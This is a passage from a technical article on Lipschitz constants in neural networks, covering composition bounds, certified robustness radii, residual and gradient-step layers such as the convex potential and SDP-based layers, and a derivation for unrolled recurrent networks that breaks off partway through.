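# Lipschitz bounds for residual, attention and normalization layers

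## Lipschitz constants and how they combine

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. For a neural network, it measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. If the constant is 5, moving any input by 0.1 in any direction moves the output by at most 0.5. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who used the condition to settle when a differential equation has a unique solution. Machine-learning researchers took it up after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible, deliberately chosen changes to an image can flip a classifier's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Szegedy's group treated the network as a sequence of operators, bounded how much each could amplify a disturbance, and got very large bounds. Researchers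 now also use Lipschitz constants to stabilize training, build invertible networks, and calibrate the noise that protects private training data.

### Constants, bounds, and where they hold

Fix a norm ‖·‖, that is, a way of measuring the size of a vector. A function f is K-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant of f, written Lip(f), is the smallest K such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Some functions have no such K. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives two one-dimensional examples: exp(x), whose slope grows without limit, and √|x|, which becomes infinitely steep at zero. The function tanh(x) has Lipschitz constant 1 because its maximum slope is 1.

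A Lipschitz bound is any number proved to be at least Lip(f), but the literature often fails to distinguish bounds from the constant itself. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, list the sigmoid's constant as 1, which the survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, corrects to 1/4. The number 1 is still a valid bound, but it is four times the constant.

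A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds at one input, near it, or on a stated set. The function x² has no finite global constant, but on the interval from −R to R its constant is 2R. A local constant therefore means little unless the set is specified, and most of the effort in bounding attention layers will go into choosing that set.

For a smooth function there is a practical way to find the constant. Let J(x) be the Jacobian at x, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Then

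Lip(f) = sup over x of ‖J(x)‖,

where ‖J‖ is the operator norm, the most that J can stretch a vector of length 1. The constant cannot be smaller than this, because very close to x the function behaves like J(x). It cannot be larger either, because the change in f between x and y is the accumulated effect of the Jacobian along the straight line joining them.

The second half of that argument needs the line between the two points to stay inside the domain, so on a restricted set the formula requires the set to be convex. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, state it for any open connected set, which is slightly too general. In a C-shaped region, two points on either side of the gap can be close together while the path between them inside the region is long, so f can differ greatly between them even if its slope is small everywhere. Their own bounds are unaffected because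 they confine each token to a ball, which is convex. The formula also covers ReLU, the function max(0, x), despite its kink at zero. By Rademacher's theorem, a locally Lipschitz function has a Jacobian almost everywhere, and the supremum over the points where it exists still gives the constant.

The operator norm depends on how one measures vectors. Two cases matter here:

- In the Euclidean norm it is the largest singular value of the matrix, also called the spectral norm.
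- In the maximum norm, which takes the largest absolute entry of a vector, it is the largest absolute row sum: add up the absolute values in each row and keep the biggest total.

A linear layer Wx + b has the Jacobian W at every input, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly the operator norm of W, regardless of the bias b. A convolution is also linear, but its full matrix is usually too big to write down. Programs estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) show in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that for a convolution these two multiplications are a forward and a backward pass through the layer. Brau and colleagues point out that power iteration approaches the norm from below. Stopping early therefore gives a number slightly below the true constant, which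 is not an upper bound.

### Three rules for combining layers

Suppose f and g are both Lipschitz. Three rules cover most of what follows.

**Composition multiplies.** Lip(g ∘ f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f). Proof: ‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ Lip(g) ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lip(g) Lip(f) ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants: Lip(f + g) ≤ Lip(f) + Lip(g). This follows from the triangle inequality, since the norm of the change in f + g is at most the norm of the change in f plus the norm of the change in g.

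**For stacked outputs, the bound is the root of the sum of the squared constants.** If h(x) concatenates the vectors f(x) and g(x), then in the Euclidean norm Lip(h) ≤ √(Lip(f)² + Lip(g)²), because ‖h(x) − h(y)‖² = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖² ≤ (Lip(f)² + Lip(g)²) ‖x − y‖².

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use these three rules to bound whole image classifiers. They add a variant of the third: if f and g read separate pieces of the input, the constant of the stacked map is only the larger of their two constants. The addition rule gives a first bound of 1 plus the constant of f for a residual block x + f(x).

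None of the rules is exact in general. The addition rule does not account for cancellation, so it gives a bound of 2 Lip(f) for f + (−f), which is zero everywhere. The composition rule can overestimate in a similar way, and this matters more because bounding a deep network means applying the rule dozens of times.

### Why the product overshoots

For a chain of linear layers and ReLUs, the composition rule gives the product bound ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖, since each ReLU contributes a factor of 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, because it takes so little computation, but also as overly conservative.

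Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), and the matrices

W₁ = [2 0; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 0; 0 2],

where the semicolon separates rows. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But multiplying out gives f(x) = (2 max(0, x₁), 2 max(0, x₂)), which is simply twice the ReLU, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. The first matrix stretches most along the first axis and the second matrix along the second axis. No single direction gets both stretches, while the product bound charges for both.

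The ReLU hardly matters in that example, but it does in the next. Let W₁ send a single number x to the pair (x, −x), and let W₂ add the two entries of a pair. The network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The output of W₁ always lies along (1, −1), which is orthogonal to (1, 1), the direction W₂ stretches most. Without the ReLU, the network would therefore output 0 for every x. The ReLU prevents this cancellation by zeroing the negative entry, but the Lipschitz constant is still only half the product bound.

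The exact Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network is the largest value of ‖W₂DW₁‖ over the activation patterns that occur on some region of inputs, where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros marking the active hidden units. With n hidden units, there may be up to 2ⁿ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so no polynomial-time method can be exact on every network unless P = NP.

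They also measured how much the product overestimates the true constant. They trained ReLU networks of several depths, with 20 neurons per layer, on synthetic two-dimensional data, where a grid search over the inputs comes close to the true constant. Their refinement, SeqLip, splits the network into pairs of neighbouring layers and accounts for the alignment within each pair.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
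|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At four layers the product is about five times too large, and at ten layers it is over a thousand times too large. Some growth of this kind is expected. Scaman and Virmaux analyze an idealized case where each matrix has one dominant stretching direction and these directions are random. They calculate that each activation layer makes the product bound looser by a factor of about π, so the bound for five linear layers is roughly 100 times too large. Real weight matrices are neither random nor dominated by one direction, which probably explains why SeqLip recovers only part of the gap. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 3.62 × 10⁷ and SeqLip gave 5.45 × 10⁶. A grid search is infeasible at that scale, so it is unknown how far these numbers are above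 the true Lipschitz constant.

### From a bound to a certified radius

The most direct use of a Lipschitz bound is to prove that small input changes cannot alter a classifier's answer. Let F(x) be the vector of scores, one per class, and let the margin M(x) be the top score minus the runner-up. If K is a Lipschitz bound for F in the Euclidean norm, the answer stays the same for every input change shorter than

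M(x) / (√2 · K).

For the answer to change, the gap between the top score and some other score must close, so it must shrink by at least M(x). A movement of length s in the score vector shrinks the gap by at most √2 · s, which happens when the top score falls and the other rises by equal amounts. An input change of length r moves the score vector by at most K · r, so the answer cannot change while r is below M(x)/(√2 · K), which is the certified radius. Luo and colleagues give the version for general p-norms, in which 2^(1−1/p) replaces √2; for the maximum norm the factor is 2.

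The radius depends on the ratio of margin to bound, so neither number means much alone. Dividing all scores by 100 divides the constant by 100 and the margin as well, and gains nothing. Nor does a big margin help when the constant is unknown or huge. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image for a standard ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual network: it starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have constant 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 at the same image. (The certificate covers stability only. A classifier that is wrong at x is provably just as wrong nearby.)

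A loose Lipschitz bound shrinks the certified radius in direct proportion. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the certified radius of a small, ordinarily trained image classifier with the smallest harmful changes an attack could find. They computed the radius with a slightly sharper formula that treats the last layer separately. The median certified radius was 0.012 and the median successful attack had length 0.97, which is larger by a factor of about 80. Most of that gap, a factor of 40, came from the Lipschitz bound exceeding the steepest slope they could find anywhere. When they trained the same network to keep its bound small relative to its margins, that factor fell to 1.4 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Training can therefore remove most of the looseness in the product rule's bound, at least in a small network.

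For large networks, by contrast, proven bounds can be extremely loose. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a 145-million-parameter transformer that matched a standard baseline's accuracy, with a proven bound of 10²⁶⁴. Its largest internal activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. Any radius computed from this bound is effectively zero.

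A local Lipschitz bound can certify a larger radius than a global one. If K holds only within distance r of x, the certified radius is the smaller of r and M(x)/(√2 · K), because the bound doesn't apply beyond r. K must also be a proven upper bound. The largest gradient norm found by sampling near x isn't enough, because it can underestimate the local Lipschitz constant.

### Measuring a sequence of tokens

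Transformers take a sequence X = (x₁, …, xₙ) of n vectors, the tokens, so there is a choice about how to measure the size of a change. Two norms recur:

- The Euclidean norm over all entries, also called the Frobenius norm: ‖X‖_F = √(|x₁|² + … + |xₙ|²), where |xᵢ| is the length of token i.
- The size of the largest token: max over i of |xᵢ|.

The largest-token norm never exceeds the Euclidean norm, and the Euclidean norm is at most √n times the largest-token norm, so a layer's Lipschitz constants in the two norms can differ by up to a factor of √n in either direction. A layer that treats every token separately, such as a linear map applied token by token, has the same constant in both. A layer that copies the first token into all n positions has constant 1 in the largest-token norm and √n in the Euclidean norm, because moving that token by 1 moves every output by 1. An attention layer comes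 close to this whenever all tokens attend to the same one.

Castin and colleagues measure changes in the Euclidean norm but limit the norm of each input token to a radius R. This is easy to misread, because the Euclidean norm of a whole input with n tokens can be as large as √n · R.

### What a new layer can do to the product

A linear map contributes the spectral norm of its matrix to the bound, and a ReLU contributes a factor of 1. Neither factor depends on the input. Other layers can be less well behaved. Their constant may be slightly above 1, which matters in a deep stack. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13 according to Luo and colleagues, so fifty of them in a row contribute a factor of about 450. The constant may also depend on data, as in batch normalization, which divides by a standard deviation measured on examples. Or it may grow with the number of tokens,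 as in the copying layer above.

A layer's Lipschitz constant can also be infinite. Kim and colleagues proved this for standard dot-product attention. It is also true of layer normalization if nothing keeps the divisor away from zero when a token's entries are nearly equal. One infinite factor makes the product infinite, even if the network's own constant is finite because earlier layers never produce the inputs that cause the problem. In that case, the solution is to prove that the layer's inputs stay within a particular set and use the layer's local constant on that set.

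## Residual blocks

A residual block applies a learned function f, called the branch, to its input x and outputs x + f(x). A skip connection carries x around the branch unchanged. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design for image classifiers because very deep networks had been hard to train without it. Transformers put a skip connection around every attention and feed-forward layer, so a Lipschitz bound for a modern transformer has to account for this addition dozens of times.

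### One plus the branch constant

The skip connection passes its input on unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The addition rule then gives, in any norm,

Lip(x + f(x)) ≤ 1 + Lip(f).

The branch is usually a short chain of layers, and the product rule bounds its Lipschitz constant. Gouk and colleagues combine the two steps. For example, if a branch consists of two convolutions of spectral norm 2 with a ReLU between them, its constant is at most 4, and the skip connection adds 1, so the block's bound is 5. When a block changes the number of channels, x and f(x) differ in size, so designers often put a linear map S on the skip connection. The bound is then ‖S‖ + Lip(f).

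The rule's value of 1 + c is exact for the branch f(x) = cx with c > 0, because the block is (1 + c)x. The branch f(x) = −cx also has constant c, but its block is (1 − c)x, which has constant |1 − c|. At c = 1 this block outputs zero for every input, so its constant is 0, while the rule gives 2. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on stabilizing the training of vision transformers, writes the rule as an equality and concludes that a residual block with a non-constant branch always expands distances. The branch −x/2 is a counterexample, since its block halves every distance.

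The bound 1 + Lip(f) ignores the direction of the branch's output, which affects how much the block stretches its input. Suppose a linear branch maps a unit vector v to a vector of length c. The block's output has length 1 + c if that vector points along v, |1 − c| if it points the opposite way, and √(1 + c²) if it is at a right angle to v. For c = 0.5, these lengths are 1.5, 0.5 and about 1.12. The bound is tight only if, somewhere in the input space, the branch preserves the direction that it stretches most.

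### Growth with depth

For a stack of N blocks the composition rule multiplies the block bounds:

(1 + Lip(f₁)) · (1 + Lip(f₂)) · … · (1 + Lip(f_N)).

For fifty residual blocks whose branches each have Lipschitz constant 0.5, the product bound is 1.5⁵⁰, about 6.4 × 10⁸. This is the network's true constant if every branch is x/2, but if every branch is −x/2, the true constant is 0.5⁵⁰, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The true constants of these two networks differ by almost 24 orders of magnitude even though their branch constants are identical.

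Fifty layers with Lipschitz constant 0.5 and no skip connections have a product bound of 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. With skip connections, the bound is at least 1 however small the branch constants are, and keeping it below 10 over fifty equal blocks requires a branch constant of at most 0.047.

Luo and colleagues extend the rule to networks with skip connections in any arrangement. They list every path from input to output, multiply the constants of the layers along each path, and add up the products. A stack of N residual blocks has 2ᴺ paths, since a path can follow either the skip connection or the branch at each block. Their second version, which they call significantly tighter, cuts the network wherever all paths meet and multiplies the bounds of the pieces. For a stack of residual blocks, the two versions give the same bound, and the second only saves computation. With two blocks, for example, the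 second version gives (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂), which expands to 1 + L₁ + L₂ + L₁L₂, with one term per path.

The path version helps explain the size of the bound. In the fifty-block example, a path through 17 branches contributes only 0.5¹⁷, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶. But there are nearly 10¹³ such paths, and the bound adds them up as though their effects all pointed the same way.

### Inverting a block

A branch constant below 1 also gives a lower bound on how far apart two outputs must be. Write F(x) = x + f(x) and L = Lip(f) < 1. The triangle inequality in reverse gives

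‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≥ ‖x − y‖ − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ (1 − L) ‖x − y‖.

Two different inputs therefore never produce the same output. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, used this to build networks that run backwards as well as forwards. For that, every vector y must also be the output of some x, which means solving y = x + f(x). Rearranged, the equation is x = y − f(x), so x must be a fixed point of the map that sends x to y − f(x). That map has Lipschitz constant L, so it is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point. The theorem also supplies the method for finding it. Start at x₀ = y and repeat

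xₖ₊₁ = y − f(xₖ).

After n steps the error is at most Lⁿ/(1 − L) times the length of the first step.

If f(x) = x/2 and y = 3, the solution is x = 2. The iteration produces 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, 2.0625, ..., halving the error each time. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes 10 steps when L = 0.5 and 66 when L = 0.9. Kim and colleagues point out that the argument works in any p-norm, which is useful for layers whose constant is easier to bound in a norm other than the Euclidean one.

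The condition L < 1 is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary. With f(x) = 2x the block is 3x, which is invertible, yet the iteration for y = 3 gives 3, −3, 9, −15 and diverges. No weaker condition on the branch constant alone guarantees invertibility, because f(x) = −x has constant exactly 1 and its block maps every input to zero.

The lower bound also implies that Lip(F⁻¹) ≤ 1/(1 − L), with equality when f(x) = −Lx. This bound is useful for one block but grows quickly when many are composed. Behrmann and colleagues used branches with three convolutions and scaled each convolution to a spectral norm of about c, which makes the branch constant at most c³, or 0.729 for c = 0.9. For the 54 blocks of their CIFAR-10 image classifier, the forward bound is then about 7 × 10¹² and the inverse bound about 4 × 10³⁰. At c = 0.5, the two bounds fall to roughly 580 and 1,350.

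| Norm of each convolution | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6.69% | 23.97% |
| 0.9 | 6.78% | 24.58% |
| 0.7 | 6.93% | 25.99% |
| 0.5 | 8.71% | 29.45% |

Invertibility by itself reduces accuracy very little. A strong guarantee of stability raises error more, by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and over five on CIFAR-100. The constraint also slowed training, increasing the time for one forward and backward pass through a batch of 128 images from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

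In practice, the inverse worked much better than the bound of 4 × 10³⁰ implies. Reconstruction errors became imperceptible after 5 to 20 iterations. The same iteration failed to recover CIFAR images from an unconstrained network, though it happened to succeed for one trained on handwritten digits. Because power iteration underestimates spectral norms, Behrmann and colleagues computed the exact norms after training to confirm that every branch was a contraction.

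Such networks can model probability densities. If F maps data to simple random noise, the density of the data depends on the logarithm of the determinant of F's Jacobian, which normally takes a lot of computation. If J is the Jacobian of f, this logarithm equals the series tr(J) − tr(J²)/2 + tr(J³)/3 − …, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The condition L < 1 makes the series converge, and five to ten terms were enough in practice. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) applies the blocks to inverse problems, which involve recovering a signal from indirect measurements. It reports that 10 to 20 iterations usually suffice, although its experiments mostly ran 50 to 100.

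### Making the branch smaller

A contraction makes a block invertible but doesn't stop the bound from growing with depth. For that, the branch constants have to shrink as the network gets deeper. The simplest way is to give each of the N branches a weight of 1/N, so that a block computes x + f(x)/N. Let κ be the largest branch constant before weighting. Then the bound for the whole stack is

(1 + κ/N)ᴺ ≤ exp(κ),

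because 1 + t ≤ exp(t) for every t. Qi and colleagues prove this for their LipsFormer, whose remaining layers have a constant of about 1 at the start of training. The number of blocks has dropped out of the bound.

An alternative is to take a weighted average of the input and the branch:

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · f(x).

Its Lipschitz constant is at most (N − 1)/N + Lip(f)/N by the addition rule. This bound is at most 1 whenever Lip(f) ≤ 1, so a stack of any depth also has a constant of at most 1. Newhouse and colleagues use this form in their Lipschitz-bounded transformers. The three designs compare as follows for fifty blocks.

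| Branch constant κ | x + f(x) | x + f(x)/50 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 × 10⁸ | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.69 | 1 |
| 5 | 8.1 × 10³⁸ | 117 | 47 |

Both remedies work only while κ stays small. If training raises the branch constants to 50, the increase cancels the weight of 1/50 and the bound returns to 2⁵⁰, so the branches' own weight matrices still need a constraint. If κ does stay near 1, each branch can change its input only slightly, so the network must build any large transformation from many small steps that reinforce one another.

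Qi and colleagues made the branch weights learnable, so their theorem describes the network only at initialization unless a further constraint holds later. Even at initialization, they didn't follow the theorem closely. Its limit for their smallest model, which has 25 blocks, is a weight of 0.04, but they started at 0.2. In short training runs, starting weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gave nearly the same accuracy, but training diverged at 0.4. Small branch weights therefore seem to matter for stability, but this model didn't need them to be as small as the theorem prescribes.

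At κ = 1 the weighted average has a bound of 1 instead of 2.69, but most of that reduction does not improve certification. With a = (N − 1)/N, the averaged block is a · (x + f(x)/(N − 1)). Suppose the branches are ReLU networks without biases, so that multiplying a branch's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. We can then move all the factors a to the end of the network, which leaves an ordinary stack with branch weight 1/(N − 1), followed by a single multiplication by aᴺ, about 0.36 for fifty blocks. That multiplication shrinks the classifier's margins and the bound by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. With biases the two designs are no longer exactly equivalent, but averaging still multiplies the signal through the skip connections by about 0.36.

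### The case against skip connections

The averaged block has a further drawback in networks where every layer has a constant of at most 1. As the gradient passes backwards through such a network during training, each layer can shorten it but never lengthen it. These reductions compound, so the network's Jacobian ends up much smaller than the bound allows, and a certificate computed with the bound of 1 understates how robust the network is. Cem Anil and colleagues identified this problem, and Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) address it in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* by making every layer preserve the gradient's length exactly. They use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and the GroupSort activation, which sorts small groups of numbers instead of setting some of them to zero.

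An averaging skip connection is a poor fit for preserving gradient length, even if the branch itself preserves it. A gradient g arriving at the block leaves as a weighted average of g and Jᵀg, where J is the branch's Jacobian. If these two vectors have equal length, their average is shorter than either unless they are identical. To preserve the length of every gradient, J would therefore have to be the identity matrix at every input. The branch would then be x plus a constant, so the block would only shift its input.

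The argument is sound for averages, but a residual block need not be an average. Take a single number x and subtract twice its ReLU:

x − 2 max(0, x) = −|x|.

The branch constant is 2, so the one-plus-branch rule gives a bound of 3. The true constant is 1, because the block's slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kink. Away from the kink, the block therefore also preserves the length of gradients. The branch constant is large, but the branch can only reduce the slope that the skip connection contributes, as in the −cx example.

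### Branches that are gradient steps

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, turned this into a general construction. Let φ be a convex function that assigns a number to each vector x, and suppose that its gradient ∇φ has Lipschitz constant at most L. The block takes one step of gradient descent on φ:

x − h∇φ(x).

**Claim.** If 0 ≤ h ≤ 2/L, the block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the Euclidean norm.

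Proof. The Jacobian of the block is I − hH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. H is symmetric. Its eigenvalues are at least 0 because φ is convex, and at most L because ∇φ is L-Lipschitz. The eigenvalues of I − hH therefore lie between 1 − hL and 1, and 1 − hL ≥ −1 because h ≤ 2/L. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue, so it is at most 1 here. By the Jacobian formula, the same is true of the block's Lipschitz constant. (With ReLU, H exists only almost everywhere, which is enough.)

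Meunier and colleagues give a proof without second derivatives. Let d = x − y and g = ∇φ(x) − ∇φ(y). For a convex φ of this kind, a standard inequality says that the inner product of d and g is at least ‖g‖²/L. Expanding the square then gives

‖d − hg‖² = ‖d‖² − 2h⟨d, g⟩ + h²‖g‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − h(2/L − h)‖g‖²,

and the last term subtracts something non-negative as long as h ≤ 2/L.

The branch constant can be as large as hL = 2, so these blocks need not be small perturbations of the identity, and their branches don't have to shrink as depth grows. However, the branch's Jacobian must be symmetric, and none of its eigenvalues can have the sign that would make the block expand distances.

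Meunier and colleagues derived the construction from differential equations. Two points that flow continuously downhill on the same convex function never get farther apart, and a residual block is one discrete step of such a flow. A flow that rotates points also keeps the distances between them constant, but a single straight step in the direction of rotation takes a point off its circle. This is the earlier right-angle case, with constant √(1 + c²). Replacing the straight step with a more accurate one yields orthogonal matrices and recovers two existing layers that have no learned nonlinear branch. One uses the Cayley transform, which turns a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative) into an orthogonal one. The other, skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), uses the matrix exponential for the same purpose.

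#### The convex potential layer

To obtain a trainable layer, Meunier and colleagues choose φ(x) = ½ Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)², where the vectors wᵢ are the rows of a weight matrix W. Its gradient is Wᵀσ(Wx + b), where σ is the ReLU, and this gradient has a constant of at most ‖W‖². With the largest permitted step the block becomes

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

This is the convex potential layer. W can be a convolution and can have any number of rows, so the branch can have any number of hidden units. When W has a single row, the layer leaves one half of the space unchanged and reflects the other half across a plane, so it preserves the length of every gradient.

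When W has more rows, the layer usually shortens some vectors. If all hidden units are active, the layer multiplies the component along a direction with singular value s by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖². This factor is −1 for the largest singular value and close to 1 for very small ones, but it is zero when s² is half of ‖W‖², so the layer removes that component. The problem that Li and colleagues describe is therefore avoidable but can still occur. In practice it was mild enough for Meunier and colleagues to train stacks of up to 1,000 convex potential layers without batch normalization, dropout or gradient clipping, although the extra depth did not improve accuracy.

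The layer needs an accurate value of ‖W‖ because an underestimate makes the step too long. If the estimate is 1% too low, the block's constant can reach 1.04, which compounds to about 7 over fifty blocks. Meunier and colleagues run one power iteration per training step and 100 before certifying. A strict certificate needs an upper bound on ‖W‖. For this, Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and approaches the norm from above.

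#### The SDP-based layer

The convex potential layer gives every hidden unit the same step size, which the single most stretched direction determines. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give each unit its own. Let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. Then the block

x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b)

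has a constant of at most 1. (They write W for the transpose of the matrix used here.) The condition on T is a semidefinite constraint, the kind that semidefinite programming, or SDP, handles, and this gives the SDP-based Lipschitz layer its name.

The proof is similar to the previous one. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the ReLU's slopes, each 0 or 1. The Jacobian is I − 2WᵀT⁻¹DW, and the matrix WᵀT⁻¹DW is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Its eigenvalues are largest when every unit is active. The non-zero ones are then those of T^(−1/2) WWᵀ T^(−1/2), which are at most 1 by the condition on T. So the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. The argument works for any activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1, including tanh and the sigmoid. It doesn't cover GELU, whose slope leaves that range, or GroupSort.

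Choosing T = ‖W‖² · I gives back the convex potential layer. Araujo and colleagues instead look for formulas that avoid both the spectral norm and a numerical SDP solver. The basic one sets each diagonal entry of T to an absolute row sum of WWᵀ:

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(WWᵀ)ᵢⱼ|.

Each diagonal entry of T − WWᵀ is then at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The formula is exact, so it needs no iteration that could be stopped too early.

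For W = [2 0; 0 1], the convex potential layer uses T = 4I. When both units are active, it multiplies the first coordinate by −1 and the second by 0.5, which halves the second coordinate. The row sums give T = diag(4, 1), and the layer then multiplies both coordinates by −1, which preserves their magnitudes. The row-sum choice isn't better for every W, though. The largest row sum of WWᵀ is at least ‖W‖², and it can be considerably larger when many rows of W overlap. Some units then take shorter steps than they would in the convex potential layer.

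#### What such layers can represent

ReLU is often considered a poor choice for 1-Lipschitz networks because a plain stack of norm-constrained linear maps and ReLUs can't represent |x| while preserving the length of gradients. A single gradient-step block can do both, up to the sign of |x|. Brau and colleagues cite a more general 2025 result by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on any closed and bounded set. It is unknown whether this extends to functions with several outputs.

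Meunier and colleagues identify a limit when every φ is quadratic. Each block then multiplies its input by a symmetric matrix of norm at most 1, and some linear maps of norm at most 1 are not products of any number of such matrices. This doesn't contradict the approximation result, which covers networks with ReLUs and a single output.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Meunier and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results for their own networks over three training runs. Their smallest radius, 36/255, is about 0.14 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

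| Network | Accuracy | At 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential, small | 75.6% | 62.3% | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| Convex potential, largest | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| Cayley | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC, 20 layers | 78.0% | 62.7% | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| SOC, 20 layers, with extra techniques | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |

The largest residual network is slightly ahead of the plain orthogonal ones at every radius. The small one is roughly level with Cayley and trains faster, taking 22 seconds per pass through the data instead of 31. With the extra techniques in the last row, including a reflecting activation and a training loss that rewards large certificates, SOC leads at the two larger radii. On CIFAR-100, the 20-layer SOC network beats the largest convex potential network at every radius (34.4% against 33.4% at the smallest). The networks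 also differ in size, optimizer and loss function, so gaps of one or two points are weak evidence that one type of layer is better.

Under a standard gradient-based attack of length 0.8 on CIFAR-10, the small convex potential network kept more than ten points more accuracy than a 10-layer SOC network, although their certified accuracies are close. Meunier and colleagues suggest that the true Lipschitz constant of their networks is well below 1, so the certificates understate the robustness. One would expect such a loose bound from layers that don't preserve the length of gradients.

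The constraint on the step size also lowers accuracy. When Meunier and colleagues fixed the step at h = 1 instead of tying it to ‖W‖, standard accuracy rose to 85.1%, but the network no longer had a known Lipschitz bound, so none of its predictions could be certified.

The accuracies reported for the SDP-based layer in the original conference paper are unreliable because of an implementation issue, according to an erratum that Araujo and colleagues added in October 2023. The issue doesn't affect the theorem about the layer, but the original figures aren't reliable evidence for the paper's claim to have beaten earlier methods.

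In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues decline to rank the designs, saying that the best choice depends on memory, computing budget and the radius one wants to certify. They do report that a 2024 comparison by Prach and colleagues found a benefit from the residual term. Newer designs have also made the distinction less clear. The 2025 block reflector layer, BRO, multiplies its input by the orthogonal matrix I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is a learned matrix. It therefore preserves length exactly, but it is also a residual block whose linear branch has Lipschitz constant 2. LipNeXt, a 2026 architecture that scales to a billion parameters, instead combines orthogonal matrices with shifts of the image.

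Training data now affects certified accuracy more than the choice between these layers does. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to eight points from adding artificially generated images, and an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five. At the smallest radius in the table, the best and worst networks differ by three points.

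## Recurrent networks unrolled through time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one vector at a time and carries a summary of what it has read, the state, from each step to the next. The simplest version updates its state by

h_t = σ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t),

where x_t is the input at step t, W is the recurrent matrix, U is the input matrix, and σ is an activation such as tanh, applied to each entry. Writing out the update for steps 1 to T turns the recurrence into an ordinary network with T layers. This is called unrolling. All the layers share the same weights, and a new input enters at each one. The designer of a residual network can scale the branches to suit a known depth, but the depth of an unrolled network is the length of its input, which may be unknown in advance. A useful bound therefore has to stay finite as T grows.

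### How a change reaches the last step

Run the network on two input sequences. Let d_t be the distance between the two states at step t, and e_t the distance between the two inputs. Since tanh and ReLU have Lipschitz constant 1,

d_t ≤ ‖W‖ d_{t−1} + ‖U‖ e_t.

Applying the same inequality to d_{t−1}, then to d_{t−2}, and so on back to the start gives

d_T ≤ ‖W‖^T d_0 + Σ_t ‖W‖^(T−t) ‖U‖ e_t,

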